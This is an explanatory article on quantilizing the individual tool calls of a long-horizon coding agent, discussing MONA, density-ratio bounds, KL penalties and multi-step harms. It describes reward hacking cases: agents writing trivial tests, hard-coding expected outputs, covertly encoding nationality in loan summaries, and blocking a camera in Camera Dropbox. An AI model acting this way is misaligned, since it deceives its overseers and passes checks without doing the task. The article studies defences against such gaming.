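# Quantilizing the individual actions of a long-horizon agent

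## Supervising an agent step by step, and why not to take the top-scored action

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that works through a task by taking many actions in a row, using the result of each to choose the next. In a coding agent, for example, a language model gets a bug report, opens files, runs tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, and stops when the bug seems fixed. Quantilization chooses an agent's action at random from the higher-scoring part of what a trusted source would propose, instead of taking the highest-scoring option as an ordinary optimizer would. Applying this rule to each action separately lets developers use an imperfect scorer to steer the agent while capping how much the scorer's mistakes can change its behavior.

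The running example is a coding agent that makes 200 tool calls per episode, where an episode is one complete run on a task. A step, or action, is a single tool call. The agent proposes the call, a scorer rates it, the computer executes it, and the environment responds. The history is everything the agent has seen and done in the episode before the current step. At step 90, it contains the bug report, the 89 earlier calls and their results.

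Because nobody wants to read 200 tool calls for every bug, a learned approval model scores each proposed call by how much the overseer would approve of it, with its longer-term usefulness in mind. For instance, a good approval model gives a high score to opening the source file behind a failing test, because the repair will depend on it, even though opening the file repairs nothing. Like any learned model, the approval model makes errors, and an agent games the approver when it takes an action that scores well because it exploits such an error. An example is a call that makes the test suite print "passed" without fixing the bug. A base model proposes the candidate calls, and its probabilities for each possible call, given the history, make up the base distribution. The example assumes that the base model proposes an approver-gaming call with probability at most 1 in 10,000 at any step.

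### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

The overseer scores each step instead of waiting to see whether the bug is gone, because an agent that learns from final outcomes can learn to manipulate its own evaluation. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the agent receives a high reward for one undesired action, as when a chatbot tells users what they would like to hear. In multi-step reward hacking, the undesired strategy runs over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for the high total reward and individually insufficient. Multi-step hacking is harder to catch because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, or take the agent into situations that no overseer knows well.

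The group, at Google DeepMind, proposed a training method against the multi-step kind: myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward, pushes the agent at each step t towards the action that maximizes

r(hₜ, aₜ) + E[ γ r(hₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(hₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + … ]

Here r is the reward, h the history, a the action, E an average over what may follow, and γ a factor of at most 1 that can discount later rewards. The bracket is what makes preparation pay: a step that earns nothing now gets reinforcement if it sets up a large reward later. MONA drops the bracket and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

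rᴵ(hₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(hₜ, aₜ)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ, the non-myopic approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's prospects. The optimization therefore covers only one step at a time, and any foresight the agent acquires has to come from the overseer's judgment that the step was sensible. Farquhar and colleagues allow a single scorer to supply the sum of the two terms, as the approval model does for the coding agent. They name Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents as a forerunner. Those agents take whichever action they expect an overseer to rate highest after thinking it over.

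Their test-writing experiment shows the difference the bracket makes. A Gemini 1.5 Flash agent reads a programming problem and writes ten unit tests for it. A second language model rates those tests for validity and correctness, but is not told to check whether they cover the problem. The agent then writes a program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. The team used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model that it was a "bad programmer" because it already solved such problems too well for training to show any gain. Both training methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program was also credited to the step in which the agent wrote the tests.

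Under ordinary RL it did flow back, and after about 500 training steps the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and submitted a program that returns its input unchanged. The MONA agent simply called Python's sorting function. Across ten random seeds per method, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent's programs did better on held-out tests.

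Filan (2025), who hosts an AI safety podcast, asked David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests too, since they were correct and the rater was supposed to reward correctness. Lindner answered that the rater probably favoured comprehensive tests a little, whatever its instructions, and that the team had never run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He regards this preference as realistic, because a human overseer would also find ten copies of one test odd. But cutting the link between steps was therefore only part of what prevented the cheat. The rest was a scorer that rated the set-up for the cheat slightly below the honest alternative.

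The scorer's ratings also must not depend on outcomes. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent summarizes a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. Ordinary RL taught the agent to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, but MONA did not. When the researchers replaced the rater's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the agent learned to encode nationality under MONA as well. An approval model based on whether episodes ended well would create the same problem.

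### The cheat that fits into one step

MONA does not reduce single-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from the test-writing task. In the second step, the agent can write a program that checks for each test input and returns the hard-coded expected output, which requires no preparation in the first step. Even if the tests are excellent, this program passes all of them without solving the problem.

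Lindner told Filan that this did happen in some runs, more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, and that the length penalty limited it, because a long list of special cases takes many characters. The paper suggests that the same penalty made the ordinary agent's trivial-test strategy more attractive, because returning a list unchanged takes fewer characters than sorting it.

The argument for accepting this leftover problem is that an agent has less room for trickery in one step than in ten, so an overseer who can choose how much to judge at once should find a short step easier to judge. The paper advises keeping steps small enough to evaluate accurately. The comparison seems right, but a learned model judges each of the coding agent's steps, so whether trickery is easier to detect depends on that particular model. A tool call that edits a function to hard-code the expected test outputs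 may come with a tidy diff and a plausible commit message, and the tests may then pass. If the approval model's training data contained few such edits, it could score this one above every honest repair.

Judging one step at a time also does not confine the damage from an overseer's mistake to that step. Filan raised an argument that Richard Ngo had made in 2020 against myopic training. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer scores it by predicting how the book will turn out. If the overseer foresees that the book will sell but not that it will be propaganda, the paragraph gets a high score, and the error rewards a long-range plan. Lindner agreed that such a policy could be optimal even under MONA, but replied that training is much less likely to find it because nothing rewards the agent for searching in that direction. Because his reply is about what training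 is likely to find, it is less reassuring about a rule that ranks thousands of candidate actions and always takes the highest-scoring one.

### What goes wrong when the top score wins

Taking the highest-scored action is the obvious way to use an approval model, and it is what the MONA objective asks for. To see the trouble, write the score of a call as two parts:

score = true approval + error

True approval is the approval the overseer would give after examining the call thoroughly. A call can rank first because its true approval is large, its error is large, or some of both, and the ranking doesn't show which. At most points in a debugging task, several sensible next steps are about equally good, so the error often determines their order. Usually this does little harm. For example, the agent might open a file when running a test would have been better.

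Large errors in the approval model are a problem even when they are rare. Suppose hard-coding the outputs deserves an approval near zero, but the model gives it 0.99. An agent that copies the base model hard-codes the outputs once in 10,000 steps, while an agent that takes the top-scored action does so every time that action is on the list.

So a longer list is worse, at least in this respect. If the base model draws N candidates independently and the base rate of gaming calls is at its assumed ceiling of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one candidate games the approver is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ. That is about 1 per cent with 100 candidates, 9.5 per cent with 1,000 and 63 per cent with 10,000. If a gaming call outscores every honest one, these are also the chances that the agent takes a gaming call on a single one of its 200 steps. The benefits of a longer list grow much more slowly. The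 best honest call among 1,000 is rarely much better than the best among 100, because there are few good ways to take the next step in fixing a bug.

Training against the score has the same problem as taking the top-scored action, because each update makes high-scoring actions more probable, including those that score highly by mistake. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, summarizes the best-known measurement of this, by Gao and colleagues. They found that as a policy optimizes harder against a learned reward model, its quality by a trusted standard first rises and then falls.

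The MONA paper also contains slight evidence that a bad enough scorer can be worse for safety than no scorer. It uses Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Farquhar and colleagues gave some agents an approval signal with heavy random noise and others no approval signal. The agents with no signal were better at avoiding the cheat, though those agents had to plan further ahead to solve the task.

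There is little direct evidence on learned approval models in this setting. Heath repeated Camera Dropbox using approval from trained classifiers instead of the exact signal. In the released reference results for the original, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary RL and never under MONA. Heath's best classifier run also showed no cheating, but the agent did the intended thing only 11.9 per cent of the time, against 99.9 per cent with exact approval. These were short pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the poor results to too little optimization. An agent that has barely learned the task has not optimized much against its scorer, so the pilot does not show whether a capable agent would exploit the scorer.

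### Sampling from the top instead

The alternative keeps the approval model and changes what the agent does with the scores. At every step:

1. Propose: take the calls the base model might make next, with their base probabilities given the history.
2. Score: have the approval model rate each of them.
3. Keep: go down the ranking from the best-scored call until the calls kept add up to a fraction q of the base probability.
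4. Sample: draw one of the kept calls at random, in proportion to its base probability, and execute it.

The agent then adds the result to the history and starts again. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer built on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. Taylor's version ranks actions by expected utility. This agent uses the approval model's score instead, and applies the rule afresh at each of its 200 steps.

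This example illustrates the procedure for a single step, using invented numbers. The base model has five possible calls, and the approval model badly overrates one of them. The last three columns give the probability of each call under different values of q.

| Proposed call | Score | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the expected outputs | 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
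| Patch the faulty function | 0.90 | 6% | 60% | 0% |
| Add a test for the bug | 0.85 | 3.99% | 39.9% | 0% |
| Run the failing test again | 0.70 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Open another file | 0.60 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With q at 0.1, the top three calls fill the quota exactly, and each becomes ten times as likely as under the base model. When a call straddles the cut, the formal definition in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) counts only the part of its probability that fits. The agent now patches the function or adds a test at nearly every such step, compared with about one in ten for the base model. It hard-codes the outputs once in 1,000 steps, ten times as often as the base model. That rate is uncomfortably high, but it can't go higher, because a quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as its base would, however wrong the score.

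The outer columns show the two extremes. At q = 1 nothing falls below the cut, so the scores have no effect and the agent imitates the base model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that if the base is a model of a good human, the resulting system is very unlikely to take over the world and about as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Lowering q is useful because judging is often easier than doing. Lindner told Filan that he regularly recognizes excellent research proposals that he would not have come up with himself. An approval model can make use of that ability, which imitation alone cannot do.

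As q approaches zero, the quantilizer keeps only the top-scored call and becomes a maximizer. Carey notes that it maximizes only over the support of the base distribution, the actions to which the base assigns nonzero probability, so no value of q lets it take an action the base would never take. That would be a real protection if the base chose from a short list of vetted actions. But a language model, unless its sampling is truncated, assigns some probability to almost any string of text, including hard-coded test outputs, so nearly all of the protection has to come from keeping q well above zero.

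## What the guarantee says about a single action

Quantilizing makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model. The proof is short, but it first requires an exact definition of the rule, because the top fraction q usually includes only part of some action's probability.

### The definition and the ceiling

Take one step, with its history fixed. Let b(a) be the base probability of action a. Rank the actions from best score to worst, ordering ties arbitrarily, and go down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to at least q. The action that brings the total to q is the threshold action. If the actions above it have a total base probability of B, a q-quantilizer chooses action a with probability

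- Q(a) = b(a)/q if a ranks above the threshold action,
- Q(a) = 1 − B/q if a is the threshold action,
- Q(a) = 0 if a ranks below it.

In the debugging step used earlier, the three best-scored calls (hard-coding the outputs, patching the function and adding a test) have a total base probability of 10 per cent. The fourth, rerunning the failing test, has 50 per cent. With q at 0.2, the agent samples from the best-scored 20 per cent of the base probability, which includes all of the first three calls' probability but only a fifth of the fourth's. The agent therefore reruns the test with probability 1 − 0.1/0.2, or 50 per cent, the same as the base model. Each of the three better-scored calls becomes five times as likely.

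Carey proves a lemma that the density ratio of an action, Q(a)/b(a), never exceeds 1/q. The ratio is exactly 1/q for actions ranked above the threshold action and zero for those below it. The threshold action raises the running total of base probability from B to at least q, so its own base probability is at least q − B. Dividing by q gives b(a)/q ≥ 1 − B/q = Q(a), so its ratio is also at most 1/q.

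The limit on harm follows directly. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning harm that the approval model does not see, and suppose it is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) c(a) = E_b[c]/q

where E_Q and E_b are averages over the quantilizer's choices and the base model's. The middle step applies the lemma to each term of the sum. It is also where the sign of the cost matters, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. A 0.1-quantilizer thus has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, which are the figures in MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper.

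This proof does not use the scores. The bound therefore holds even if an adversary who knows the agent's selection probabilities assigns the costs to do the most harm, as long as the base model's expected cost stays the same. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, which is safe enough even if you can't vouch for any particular apple. A quantilizer picks from a smaller heap, in which the rotten share may be up to 1/q times larger.

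### Why no other rule scores higher under the same limit

Many rules, including imitation of the base model, satisfy this guarantee for every non-negative cost function. Taylor proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score among them.

To see why, consider a cost function that is 1 for one action and 0 for every other. The expected cost is then the probability of taking that action, so any rule that meets the guarantee must keep every action's probability at or below b(a)/q. To maximize expected score within these limits, a rule gives the best-scored action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A rule that gave probability to a worse action while a better one was below its limit could raise its expected score by moving some of that probability to the better one. This procedure gives exactly the quantilizer,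 with the threshold action getting whatever probability remains.

In the debugging step, the base model's expected score is 0.678 and the 0.1-quantilizer's is 0.880. Any rule with an expected score above 0.880 must make some call more than ten times as likely as the base model does, and would break the guarantee if that call were the harmful one.

Financial mathematics has the same result for losses. Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) proves that it equals the highest expected loss obtainable by reweighting the outcomes under a fixed cap on the density ratio. *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* (2021) gives the weights that achieve this maximum as 1/α for losses above the cut-off and zero for losses below it. Replacing losses with scores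 and α with q gives a quantilizer, whose expected score is the average over the top fraction q of the base model's proposals.

The theorem concerns the approval model's score, not true approval. It also assumes that the developers know nothing about which actions have high costs. They do know a little about gaming, because actions that exploit the scorer's errors should cluster near the top of the ranking. They could discard the top 0.01 per cent of base probability and sample from the next 10 per cent. In the debugging step, this would remove the hard-coding call with almost no loss in score, and the ceiling of 1/q would still hold wherever gaming calls ranked. But discarding the top only removes gaming calls if they outrank the legitimate ones, so a hard-coding call that ranked second to the patch would remain.

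### The chance of gaming at one step

Let p be the total base probability of all approver-gaming actions at a step. If the approval model ranks every one of them at the top, the quantilizer games with probability

min(1, p/q)

and with any other ranking it games no more often than that. For the coding agent, with p at 0.0001 and q at 0.1, this gives the 1 in 1,000 of the debugging step. Lowering q to 0.01 raises the rate to 1 in 100, and lowering q to 0.001 raises it to 1 in 10. When q comes down to p, the gaming actions fill the whole quota and every selected action games, just as a maximizer's would.

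The probability p is a total. A language model can write the same hard-coded answers in thousands of slightly different ways, and p includes the minute probability of each. A developer who estimated p from one wording of one known exploit would underestimate it.

Tom Everitt and colleagues obtained a similar ratio for a different kind of agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their agent moves between states, a few of which are corrupt and may display a high reward while giving none. In the worst case, an agent that seeks the highest displayed reward ends up in a corrupt state and gets almost no reward. The quantilising agent instead picks a state at random from those displaying at least some threshold reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, and high rewards are common enough, its average shortfall is at most about 6 per cent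 of the maximum reward.

That figure again comes from p/q. The best threshold is about 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by assumption at least 3.2 per cent of all states reach it. So at most 0.1/3.2 of the candidates, about 3 per cent, are corrupt, and the sound ones fall short of the maximum reward by at most another 3 per cent. According to the paper, the bound becomes vacuous if there are enough corrupt states to fill the candidate set.

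Randomness alone does not keep an agent out of corrupt states. In one of the paper's examples, a single action leads to a sound state and many actions lead to a corrupt state that shows a slightly higher reward. Two standard ways of randomizing, one that smoothly favors higher-valued actions and one that takes the best action except for occasional random moves, both end up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. The quantilizing agent splits its choices evenly between the two states because it samples states rather than actions. The coding agent samples actions, so it lacks this protection against a trick that can be carried out in many ways, and depends instead on the base model giving those ways a small total probability.

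### Unseen benefits and unseen harms

The cost theorem assumes that whatever the score misses is harmful or neutral. Carey drops this assumption and splits an action's true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent is given, and an implicit reward, which it never sees. For the coding agent, the explicit reward is the approval model's score and the implicit reward is everything the score leaves out, so a cost is a negative implicit reward. He assumes only that the base distribution's average implicit reward is at least −k, for some number k. He then asks what performance each selection rule can guarantee for every implicit reward that meets this condition.

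Suppose first that the unseen reward has an upper limit m, while unseen harm can be as large as you like. The q-quantilizer then guarantees a performance of at least

E_Q[score] − k/q − m(1 − q)/q

and for any rule that sticks to actions the base might take, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good. Rules that step outside the base's repertoire have no guarantee at all, since the condition says nothing about actions the base never takes. With m at zero, the formula is the cost theorem again. If the only error in the debugging step is the hard-coding call, which scores 0.99 and deserves nothing, then k is about 0.0001 and the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.879. Imitation guarantees 0.678.

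The last term is there because unseen benefits can cancel out unseen harms in the base model's average. Suppose nine-tenths of its proposals each do unseen good of 1, and the remaining tenth each do unseen harm of 9. The average is zero, but if the approval model ranks the harmful tenth highest, a 0.1-quantilizer loses 9 every time.

Unseen benefits are quite plausible for a coding agent. The base model in the example reruns the failing test half the time, and the 0.1-quantilizer never does. If those reruns catch mistakes and the approval model undervalues this, the agent has given up something useful, and no bound on cost will reflect that loss. This may explain one of the limits that MIRI reports from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers do badly when the base's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

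If instead unseen harm has a limit m and unseen benefit has none, quantilizing loses its advantage. Taking the top-scored action guarantees that action's score minus m, and imitation guarantees the base's expected score minus k. Carey's theorem is that no rule can guarantee more than either figure. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because it bounds a rule's worst case by a weighted average of the two figures, which can exceed the smaller but not the larger. A quantilizer therefore still can't beat the better of imitation and maximization. A sandbox that limited the harm of any single call to a small amount would be a reason to maximize. But if a call could do up to 1 unit of harm on the debugging step's scale, maximizing would guarantee only −0.01, and imitation would be much better.

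If gains and losses are both unbounded, only imitating the base distribution guarantees anything. Any other rule takes some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. An adversary can assign a loss to the first and a gain to the second, sized to cancel out under the base distribution. By making both larger, the adversary can lower the rule's expected performance without limit.

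The unlimited case is probably the most realistic model of a general-purpose agent with far-reaching effects in the world, which is discouraging. But all of these failures concern net performance, which adds harms and benefits together. The number of times an agent games its approver can't be negative, so it counts as a cost in all of Carey's settings, and the limit of p/q on gaming holds in each. The developers do lose any assurance that an agent that rarely games its approver is also doing good work.

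Usefulness can also disappear when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses an agent that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing with q equal to the share of base outputs that clear it. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to the base average as the threshold rises, because nearly all very high scores then come from very large errors. The average true value keeps rising instead if the errors are independent and extreme ones are rare enough. So a smaller q may increase the risk of gaming without increasing real approval.

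### Why a limit on KL divergence is weaker

Developers of language models already have a common way of keeping a trained model close to its base, which is to penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(P‖b) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/b(a))

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over the actions that the new rule P takes. It can stay low even if a rare action has an enormous density ratio, because the average uses the logarithm of that ratio and weights it by the action's small probability under P.

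Suppose training makes the coding agent 1,000 times as likely to game, raising the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and lowers the probability of every other call in proportion. The KL divergence from the base is 0.1 × ln(1,000) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999), or about 0.60 nats. A 0.1-quantilizer that fills its quota exactly has a divergence of ln(10), or about 2.30 nats, because every action it takes has a density ratio of 10. By this measure, the trained agent is much closer to the base than the quantilizer is, even though it games on a tenth of its steps and the quantilizer games on a thousandth.

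A limit on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the density ratio itself and subtracts 1, restricts rare actions more tightly. The table below gives the highest gaming rate that each limit allows when it is set to the value the 0.1-quantilizer reaches, again from a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| What the developers limit | Value for a 0.1-quantilizer | Highest gaming rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
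| KL divergence | 2.30 | 32% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 3% |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 0.1% |

To hold gaming to 0.1 per cent by a KL limit alone, the developers would have to set the limit at about 0.0014, which leaves hardly any room for useful changes. KL and the logarithm of the largest density ratio are both Rényi divergences. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) sets out that KL has order 1 and the logarithm of the largest ratio has infinite order. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) records that these divergences never decrease as the order rises. A cap of 1/q on the ratio therefore keeps KL at or below ln(1/q), but no positive limit on KL caps the ratio of an action that is rare enough.

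Some experimental evidence supports moving away from KL. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compared KL and chi-squared penalties in traffic control, pandemic mitigation, blood glucose regulation and training a language model from human feedback. The chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to how strongly they applied it and often led to higher true reward. They did not test a cap on the density ratio, so the comparison supports moving away from KL but is not direct evidence for quantilizing.

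An optimizer's behavior under a KL penalty also depends on the size of the scorer's errors. If the agent maximizes its expected score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty, its optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to b(a) × exp(score/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that the odds between two outputs are therefore their base odds multiplied by exp(score difference/β). *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that a hack and a genuine answer keep their base odds when they get the same score. Two actions that both rank above a quantilizer's threshold also keep their base odds, no matter how far apart their scores are.

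With β set to 0.05 in the debugging step, the penalized optimizer hard-codes the outputs 0.7 per cent of the time, seven times as often as the 0.1-quantilizer, and its expected score of 0.867 is slightly lower than the quantilizer's. If the approval model's error grows so that the hard-coding call scores 1.5 instead of 0.99, the penalized optimizer makes that call 99.5 per cent of the time. The quantilizer still makes it 0.1 per cent of the time, because the call was already at the top of the ranking. Keeping the scores within a fixed range prevents the worst of this, but the resulting cap on the density ratio depends on the range and on β, and is easily in the thousands.

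For heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues prove that however small the KL budget and however high the target expected score, some distribution stays within the budget and exceeds the target. It shifts a small amount of probability onto outputs with extreme scores, and if those scores are errors, the true value barely changes. They checked two open-source reward models and found score distributions consistent with light tails. When they searched for nonsense strings that scored well, the best one was so improbable under the base model that using it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats for a negligible gain. A KL penalty deters behavior that improbable, but gaming with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 is much harder for it to deter.

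Replacing a KL limit with a density-ratio cap does not fix a bad base distribution. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a base model that imitates trusted people by ideal Bayesian prediction. In a situation unlike any in its training data, those data don't rule out that the people would start behaving in some simple new way, such as pursuing reward by any means, so the model gives that behavior a probability that is far from negligible. An agent held near the base by KL can then adopt that behavior with little KL divergence. The paper's theorem concerns KL, but it relies on the base giving the bad policy a definite share of its probability, which undermines a ratio cap too. If p jumps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 when the coding agent meets an unfamiliar repository, a 0.1-quantilizer may game on half of its steps there without exceeding its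 cap.

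## What happens to the guarantee over a long episode

The limit of 1/q applies to one action, chosen after one history. The coding agent makes 200 such choices per episode, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. If single actions cause the harm, the risks from each step add up and the total stays moderate. But the density ratios multiply over a sequence, so if harm comes from a whole sequence of actions, the limit after 200 steps is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

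### Multiplying and adding

The probability of a complete episode is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the probability that the agent takes its action and the probability that the environment responds as it does. Replacing the base model with a quantilizer changes only the agent's part, because a test suite gives the same output however the agent came to run it. Dividing one episode probability by the other therefore cancels the environment's part:

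P_Q(episode) / P_b(episode) = Q(a₁|h₁)/b(a₁|h₁) × … × Q(a_T|h_T)/b(a_T|h_T) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ

At each of the T steps in an episode, the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the base model to take any given action, so any whole episode is at most (1/q)ᵀ times as likely under the quantilizer. If C is a non-negative cost that can depend on everything in the episode, the quantilizer's expected C is at most (1/q)ᵀ times the base model's, by the same argument as for a single action.

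With q at 0.5 and 100 steps, that factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even if the base model caused a disaster in one of a billion billion episodes, this bound would allow the quantilizer to cause it every time. Keeping the factor to 100 over 100 steps requires a q of about 0.955, the hundredth root of 1/100. Such an agent discards only the worst-scored 4.5 per cent of proposals at each step, so it behaves much like the base model. In the earlier debugging step, it would patch the faulty function 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the base model.

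Harm that belongs to single actions allows a much better bound. Suppose that at every history the agent reaches, the base model would game the approver with probability at most p. Given that history, the quantilizer games with probability at most p/q. Adding this up over T steps gives an expected number of gaming actions of at most

Tp/q

The chance of at least one gaming action can't exceed the expected number of gaming actions, so Tp/q is also an upper bound on that chance. For the coding agent at q = 0.1, the bound is 200 × 0.0001/0.1 = 0.2, compared with 0.02 for the base model. Multiplying the chances of not gaming at each step gives a slightly tighter bound of 0.181. Neither bound requires the steps to be independent.

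The table shows both limits for a 200-step episode.

| q | Expected gaming actions, at most | Multiplier on harm from the whole sequence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.977 | 0.0205 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | about 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10²⁰⁰ |

The additive bound contains only one factor of 1/q because it makes the strong assumption that the base model stays within the limit p at every history the quantilizer reaches, however odd. If the developers know only how often the base model games on average in its own episodes, they also have to allow for the quantilizer reaching bad histories more often than the base model does. The factor for an action at step t is then (1/q)ᵗ, which removes most of the additive bound's advantage.

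### Five nudges

An agent can reach the product bound. Suppose that some harm needs five nudges, each available at one particular step, and that the base model makes each with probability 0.1 at that step. The base model then causes the harm in 0.1⁵ of episodes, or one in 100,000. If the approval model ranks each nudge above all the alternatives, a 0.1-quantilizer makes each with probability 0.1/0.1 = 1. It therefore causes the harm in every episode, which is exactly (1/q)⁵ times as often.

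For example, the coding agent copies a real database password into the test configuration so that the tests can connect. It turns on detailed logging to see why one test fails, and later switches off a filter that hides part of the log. It attaches the log to the build report, then makes the report public so that an outside contributor can help. Each call makes the bug easier to fix, so a high score from the approval model is reasonable, but together the calls publish the password.

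The exponent is five because the other 195 steps don't affect the harm. The multiplier of 10²⁰⁰ is therefore extremely pessimistic for any harm that depends on a few choices. But developers seldom know in advance how many choices an unforeseen harm depends on, and five were enough to make this one certain. With q at 0.5, the same five nudges would happen together once in 3,125 episodes, 32 times as often as under the base model.

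The chain also requires the approval model to rank every step highly. If its ranking were unrelated to the nudges, the quantilizer would make each one about as often as the base model does, and if even one fell below the cutoff, the harm would not happen. An approval model could stop the whole sequence by ranking the publication of the log low because it contains the password. The danger comes from errors with a common cause, such as ranking any action that speeds up debugging highly without accounting for what it exposes.

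Publishing the report exposes the password, but attributing the harm to that last action doesn't make the additive bound apply. Once the first four nudges are in the history, the base model makes the fifth with probability 0.1, which is 1,000 times the ceiling that the running example assumes for gaming. The base model is fairly safe only because it makes the first four nudges in one episode in 10,000, whereas the quantilizer makes them in every episode.

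### Where the base model seldom goes

The same thing can happen without any harmful chain, because a quantilized agent spends its time in situations its base model rarely reaches. By step 90, the agent's history can be up to 10⁸⁹ times as likely under the 0.1-quantilizer as under the base model. Developers may watch the base model for millions of episodes and still learn nothing about what the base model would propose in those situations.

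If p(h) is the base model's chance of gaming after history h, the additive bound becomes

(average of p(h₁) + … + p(h_T) over the quantilizer's own episodes) / q

A few bad histories can dominate this sum. Suppose p(h) is 1 in 10,000 at 180 of the 200 steps and 1 in 100 at the other 20, which occur in histories the base model almost never reaches on its own. At q = 0.1, the ordinary steps contribute at most 0.18 expected gaming actions per episode and the unusual ones at most 2. The additive bound still holds, but a limit of 2.18 per episode gives the developers no reassurance.

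An unfamiliar history does not necessarily make tricks more likely. An agent that has made well-judged calls so far may leave a tidy repository and a clear diagnosis, and a base model that tends to continue in the style of its context might then propose fewer tricks than usual. A history is more worrying if the agent has tried every well-scored repair and the test still fails. Few honest proposals may remain, which would give tricks a larger share of the base probability.

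### Repeated games

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent repeatedly faces the same sort of decision. Quantilizing each round separately multiplies the density ratio, as above, while quantilizing once over a plan for all the rounds keeps the ratio at 1/q but hardly improves on the base.

Quantilizing whole episodes improves the score much less than quantilizing each action. Suppose an episode has 200 independent steps, and the scores of the base model's actions follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation at each step. Quantilizing each step at q = 0.1 raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations per step. Choosing from the top tenth of whole episodes raises it by only about 0.12 standard deviations per step, because high and low scores largely cancel out over 200 steps. To match the step-by-step agent,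 the developers would have to lower q for whole episodes to roughly 10⁻¹³⁵.

Taylor also considered a sequence of independent games whose utilities and costs add up. Developers can then quantilize each game separately and add the costs, just as Tp/q adds the risks of gaming. An agent that answers 200 unrelated customer questions might come close to this structure. The coding agent's steps are much less independent, because call 90 works on files that the first 89 calls have changed.

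### The bits argument

One criticism of quantilizing is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer with a narrow output channel, an idea that many people in AI safety had already considered and found unsatisfying. Picking from the top fraction q of a distribution amounts to log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ should do about as well at any goal as a perfect optimizer that has only n bits to specify its plan. If plans are drawn at random from the base distribution, the first one in the top 2⁻ⁿ will usually turn up around position 2ⁿ. Writing down that position takes about n bits, so the optimizer can roughly match the quantilizer. The converse requires a base distribution that gives enough probability to every plan with a short description.

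At q = 0.1, the channel carries only about 3.3 bits per step. Ten steps carry 33 bits, enough to single out one person from everyone alive, and 200 steps carry 664 bits, enough to spell out an 83-character command at eight bits per character. An adversary who built the scorer could use these bits to steer the agent towards a particular damaging result, even though each call would look fairly normal.

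But the agent gets at most 3.3 of the 664 bits at a time, and the approval model's ranking determines which actions they favor. An agent that chooses ordinary-looking actions because they serve its own distant goal uses all its bits for one plan. In the coding agent, each ranking reflects how sensible a call would seem to the overseer at that point, so the bits add up to a single plan only if the overseer's foresight or a consistent error in the approval model connects the choices. The five nudges show that a consistent error is enough, but this is a much more specific concern than the total of 664 bits suggests.

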